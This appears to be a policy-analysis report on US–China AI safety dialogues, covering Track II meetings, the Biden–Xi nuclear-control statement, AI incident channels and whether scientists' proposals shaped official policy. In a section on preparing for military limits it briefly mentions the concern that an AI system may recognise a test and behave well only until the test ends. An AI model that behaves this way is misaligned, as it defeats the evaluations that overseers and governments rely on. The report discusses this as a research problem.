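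The INHR group turned next to AI and biotechnology. Its 20 recommendations of December 2025 are mostly safety rules. It recommends, for example, that governments have AI models tested for dangerous biological capabilities, screen orders for synthetic DNA and name an official contact for other countries. Fourteen organisations endorsed the recommendations, including Concordia AI, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre and Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security. One recommendation, to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention with a process for scientific advice, concerns what states themselves may do. The others would do little to limit armed forces' own use of AI.

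### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

The two governments have jointly accepted one clear military limit on AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The statement covers only the decision itself, so both militaries remain free to use AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets and advise the person deciding. It also includes no verification, which would be difficult to add without giving a rival access to nuclear command systems.

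Some evidence connects the statement to unofficial talks. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that the American and Chinese participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had reached a common understanding that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents later endorsed a very similar position. In the South China Morning Post's *Nuclear weapons and poison pills*, a participant in unofficial talks said both sides were intent on defining a human in the loop for weapons of mass destruction. One of the Americans in Thailand told DefenseScoop that without Track II dialogues, the 2023 Biden–Xi summit would probably not have produced results on AI.

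This shows that experts had discussed the idea before the presidents adopted it, but not that the presidents got it from them. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, so American officials didn't need an unofficial meeting to suggest it. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) attributes Xi's agreement to "a year of grinding diplomacy" between governments. The most likely contribution of the unofficial talks was to show American officials that Chinese experts could accept such wording, but neither government has confirmed this.

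### Which topics look possible to discuss

Two studies have tried to identify subjects on which American and Chinese officials could make progress. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 policy and company documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. They read each document line by line in its original language and labelled passages by the risk or policy discussed. They then used 430 passages to judge whether the countries' overlap on each subject was strong, moderate or weak.

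The overlap was strong on making AI systems reliable and transparent to users, using AI to improve safety, and consulting companies and experts. It was only moderate on dangerous capabilities as a whole, though Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong" agreement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The two countries still approached these risks differently. American documents focused on how much a model would add to someone's ability to make a weapon, while a Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A draft Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference.

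The study contains little about military limits because its risk categories did not include armed forces' use of AI. The lead author works for the Safe AI Forum, and the categories are closer to the forum's concerns than to a defence ministry's. Much of the American evidence is also out of date because it came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded before the paper appeared.

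In September 2026 the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel published a poll in *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology. Seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six participants in Track II or AI safety work, rated 12 topics. They scored each from 1 to 5 on the chance that an official dialogue could make meaningful progress and on the topic's importance in reducing serious risks.

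Both groups thought cooperation valuable but disagreed about what was feasible. The former officials rated only nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software above 50 per cent for feasibility. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, nuclear risk ranked near the top, along with chemical and biological threats, biosecurity controls on models, and non-state actors.

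Kimmel's sample of thirteen people, drawn from personal contacts and referrals, is too small to measure expert opinion. The former officials were all American, so they were guessing what Beijing would accept. Their doubts still deserve some weight because they had watched official dialogues with China fail, which the Track II participants had less reason to dwell on. Nuclear risk is a military subject, and its high rating suggests that an earlier agreement makes further talks look easier. Kimmel attributes the high ratings of the other leading topics to the two governments' generally aligned interests, but those topics also require little sacrifice from either military.

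### Incident talks on the naval model

Some proposals would ask armed forces to report accidents rather than accept limits. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers regularly discuss maritime safety. The two sides would agree on definitions of AI incidents, share information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. The dialogue would have military and civilian subgroups, while existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

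This is closer to the tabletop case than any IDAIS statement. Green-Land would know whom to call after the pilot's death, and the two sides would already have agreed on what to report. But a review would be harder than one after a collision at sea, because both navies can bring radar tracks and video of a collision, while the evidence of an algorithm's error is on one side's computers. The review would need something like the investigation standards the INHR group proposed.

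The naval talks have also been fragile. South China Morning Post's *China, US militaries hold fresh talks* notes that the agreement is more than 25 years old but that the talks stopped in 2022 before resuming. Kimmel recalls that during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart by the Defense Telephone Link, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Godek and Elmgren propose adapting that link for military AI. They argue that dialogues last when meetings are regular and the scope is narrow, which is a good reason to start with routine work on definitions and notification but less reason to expect communication to hold up in a crisis.

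The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan classes such arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They are not arms control, in Lonergan's view, because they restrain neither side's AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also warns against treating the new official dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. It describes even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines as too ambitious for the next phase.

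### Preparation or avoidance

Supporters of civilian safety talks can argue that they prepare for military limits by starting where agreement is possible. China's military has been unwilling to discuss AI with the Pentagon, according to CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*. A dialogue that insisted on discussing weapons might therefore have no Chinese officers to talk to. Meanwhile, scientists can work on problems that armies share. One is that a system may recognise a test and behave well only until the test is over. The 22 military practices don't address this problem, which has worried the IDAIS scientists since 2024. If they find a reliable way to detect such behaviour, military testers will need it too, and without it a government could not credibly promise to field only safe weapons.

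However, the scientists may have found agreement partly by leaving out what divides the two states. A government can endorse the London statement, restrict criminals' access to powerful models and keep the same models for its own cyber units. That would make the public safer from criminals but widen the gap between what states and everyone else can do. The governments have been much more reluctant to make commitments about their own forces. In 2026 both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

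The argument that these dialogues avoid military AI is stronger for IDAIS, whose scientists moved further from the subject of state weapons in London than they had been in Beijing. It is weaker for the INHR dialogue because that produced guidelines an army could adopt immediately. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests a more direct route, in which the United States would use the nuclear statement as the basis for an official dialogue on military AI. That dialogue could start from the INHR guidelines, but only if China sent people who could speak for its armed forces.

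## How did Beijing and Washington treat these channels?

State-backed institutes in China hosted two of the IDAIS meetings, and senior Chinese officials met the scientists in Beijing. American officials kept more distance. Under President Biden, they heard from participants and sometimes used the dialogues to float ideas. When President Trump's officials discuss AI talks with China, they usually mean the official talks, which the two governments revived in 2026.

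### Officials and hosts in China

On the second day of the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI developer 01.AI. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. This description comes from the organisers, who did not name the officials. Officials with no plans to act would probably have given the same impression out of politeness.

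A public speech later that month is better evidence of the government's position. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, told the China Development Forum that AI might exceed human ability in some domains and threaten humanity's common interests. Concordia AI found no new official position in the speech but thought Wu had reaffirmed the government's interest in international cooperation.

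The choice of hosts is stronger evidence of official approval. The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) and Shanghai AI Laboratory both have state backing, and it is very unlikely that either would host foreign scientists to discuss AI risk against the government's wishes. BAAI's leaders also signed the Beijing statement, as did Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, three months before the two countries' presidents agreed to resume official talks. She has been useful to both sides because foreigners can take her views as a hint of what Chinese diplomats might accept, and Beijing can still disown them since she no longer holds that post.

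### Did the scientists' ideas reach Chinese policy?

The best case that these dialogues influenced Beijing is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China in international discussions and advises the Chinese government. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Three of its leading figures, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, signed the Beijing red lines.

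The timing is also consistent with IDAIS having influenced Beijing. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two IDAIS founders, publicly called for a Chinese AI safety institute in July 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. China set up its version seven months later.

However, IDAIS was at most one of several influences, and the same people might have built the association without it. Singer and colleagues trace the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who were already worried about AI risk in the late 2010s. They argue that AI safety became a legitimate policy subject through Chinese participation in international events and statements, such as Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and a statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

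Before the first IDAIS meeting, at Ditchley Park, Chinese officials had also spoken about losing control of AI. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations warned the Security Council against letting AI become a "runaway wild horse" and said people must be able to stop it. The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements by MIRI, an American group that wants governments to coordinate on AI. The foreign ministry published China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 20 October 2023, the day the Ditchley Park meeting ended, so the meeting can hardly have shaped it.

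The dialogues' influence on later statements is harder to judge. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI, including early-warning and emergency-response systems. The scientists had asked in Venice for early-warning thresholds and plans for AI emergencies. But ChinaTalk notes that the Communist Party's Third Plenum had already put AI safety in a passage on large public dangers such as natural disasters. Any government planning for disasters talks about early warning, so Xi could have used these words without having heard of the Venice proposals.

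The scientists' more demanding proposals have made less progress. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, signed the call to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety, but later that month he suggested 10 or 15 per cent at a Chinese roundtable. Singer and colleagues found that, as of June 2025, CnAISDA had not yet led to substantive safety policy in China, particularly on rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models. The association does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Singer and colleagues thought the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* is more dismissive, calling CnAISDA a loose network without a secretariat.

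Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through CAICT and renewed them under CnAISDA's name in 2025, but DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, was missing from the second round. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the separate international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance was also uneven elsewhere. The scientists' ideas therefore seem to have influenced China's diplomacy more than its regulation.

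### Washington under Biden

Before the military AI dialogue met in Thailand in May 2024, its American members told Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices what they planned to do. They expected to meet the officials again afterwards to discuss the results, DefenseScoop reported. One participant, a former official, also described seeing old colleagues to "debrief over a beer" and hoping that the Chinese did something similar. This shows that the Pentagon was informed, but not that it approved the group's proposals or acted on them.

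The same participant credited Track II with the official AI talks that Biden and Xi agreed to at their November 2023 summit. AI was so complicated, the participant said, that somebody first had to "set the table" and make officials comfortable enough to recommend talks to their leaders.

That is plausible, since few officials want to bring a president a subject they don't understand. But the witness was anonymous and was assessing a project they had worked on. AI also had both governments' attention that month because they had just signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for international cooperation on AI risks. The dialogues may have made the decision easier, but there is no good reason to think it depended on them.

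Jack Shanahan, the retired general in the same dialogue, went further, telling NPR that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the Track II level. Sarah Beran, who used Track II from inside Biden's White House, gave a firmer account, but it concerns military contacts, not AI.

### How official talks stalled and revived

The official talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024 produced no joint statement or project. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from technical ministries, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about controls on chip exports. Geopolitechs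 thinks Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risk.

After Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in a second round of talks, and the two governments argued mainly about chips. Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking ability alarmed both governments in April 2026, seems to have changed this. On 10 May, American officials told reporters that they wanted to explore a "channel of communication on AI matters" at the coming Beijing summit, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that members of Congress were pressing the administration to sharpen its position on AI safety for the official talks before the trip began.

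The governments described the result differently. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that the leaders had discussed guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them while the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Concordia AI reported that he expected talks within four to eight weeks, but few details were public by 11 July.

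Relations worsened on 8 September, when three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation (training one model on another's output). China called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and said afterwards that the dialogue now existed. According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Bessent had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

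The officials who negotiate trade also handle AI in these meetings. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. This gives AI regular attention from people close to both presidents, but it also makes it easier to exchange safety measures for concessions on tariffs or chips.

On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a modest one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the countries had established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and had agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. China confirmed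 both the dialogue and the channel the next day.

Beijing and Washington could not agree on what to call the subject. The White House said both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference may be harmless, since the American side uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. It could cause trouble if either side later argued that the agreement did not cover an incident because the system involved was not superintelligent.

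The incident channel had larger gaps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The precedents are also poor. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed in Washington to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work might help if an AI incident involved their armed forces.

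Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). It is unclear what the guardrails require or whether the dialogue held its planned November session.

### Did Bessent take his agenda from the scientists?

Bessent's focus on non-state actors closely resembles that of the London statement, which the IDAIS scientists signed less than a month before the Beijing summit. The more likely explanation is that Bessent and the scientists were both reacting to Anthropic's Mythos model, not that the scientists influenced him. Anthropic had restricted the model shortly before the scientists met, and Bessent mentioned it in the same interview in which he promised the protocol. Non-state actors are also an easy subject for rival governments to agree on.

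Bessent and the scientists disagreed about the remedy. The scientists wanted a legal compact, and the London statement argued for binding rules. Bessent, who may not have read the statement, praised American companies for cooperating voluntarily and said he didn't want to stifle innovation.

Bessent's later plans were closer to what unofficial groups had proposed. In a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations on 10 November, he said he expected the governments to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The National Committee and its Chinese partners had recommended official talks on testing a year earlier. In an article on 12 May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had also proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate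 about AI incidents. But American officials had raised the idea of a channel two days before her article, so she cannot have been the source of that idea.

A briefing record or borrowed wording would be much stronger evidence of influence than the speech. The speech does show that a senior Trump official was comfortable presenting his AI diplomacy to an organisation that runs Track II dialogues. This suggests that the administration doesn't regard such organisations as a nuisance, but it isn't an endorsement of their talks with China.

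Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economic dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told NPR in September that Track II talks need some government support on both sides. He said such talks could gain time and do preparatory work, but could not make up for a lack of leadership.

### Objections to the talks

Many critics worry about spying, but one American in the military AI dialogue accepted it as a quick way to get messages to Beijing. Former officials argue that Washington also gains information from government talks. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that dialogue shows Americans where Chinese AI is going and helps them find and learn to exploit vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument is a good answer to Americans who fear giving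 too much away, but it would also give Chinese officials who read it a new reason to say less.

Leaks are more serious when the subject itself is dangerous. To test whether a model can help make a pathogen, evaluators need difficult questions and reliable answers, which could also teach someone trying to make a weapon. Keeping the questions secret, much as Scott Singer of Carnegie has proposed, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a technique for drawing out a model's hidden abilities works equally well for an attacker. The governments now plan to exchange testing methods, so their own officials will face the same problem.

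Other critics point out that the two sides are not equally independent. An American professor can criticise the White House at a dialogue and keep their job, whereas Chinese participants need the party's permission to attend. The American side may therefore mistake an official position for a scientist's opinion. But a Chinese scientist with no official connections would have little chance of changing policy, and the Americans in Thailand had spoken to the Pentagon beforehand. The imbalance is a better reason to discount agreeable statements from Chinese participants than to avoid the dialogues.

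McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes the strongest American case against expecting much from official talks. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, argues that Beijing uses safety dialogues to seek the technology it needs to catch up, and that any agreement would be impossible to verify. He would still hold narrow safety talks, but combine them with much tighter export controls so that China falls far enough behind to want limits on American AI.

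Chinese experts suspect that the United States could use AI governance to hold China back. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who has taken part in Track II talks on AI, said China hoped Washington would distinguish AI governance from "technological containment", according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept being brought under compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined. In September, American AI companies called for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced AI, which could preserve their lead. NPR reported that the idea was poorly received in China.

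The usual reply is to choose subjects that give neither country an advantage. Cai herself favours reciprocal exchanges on incidents and testing methods, limited to high-risk problems. Sun thinks an alert system could work without strategic trust, because both countries only have to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. Beijing seems willing to cooperate at least to that extent. Xi agreed to the guardrails even though, according to BigGo Finance, the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting.
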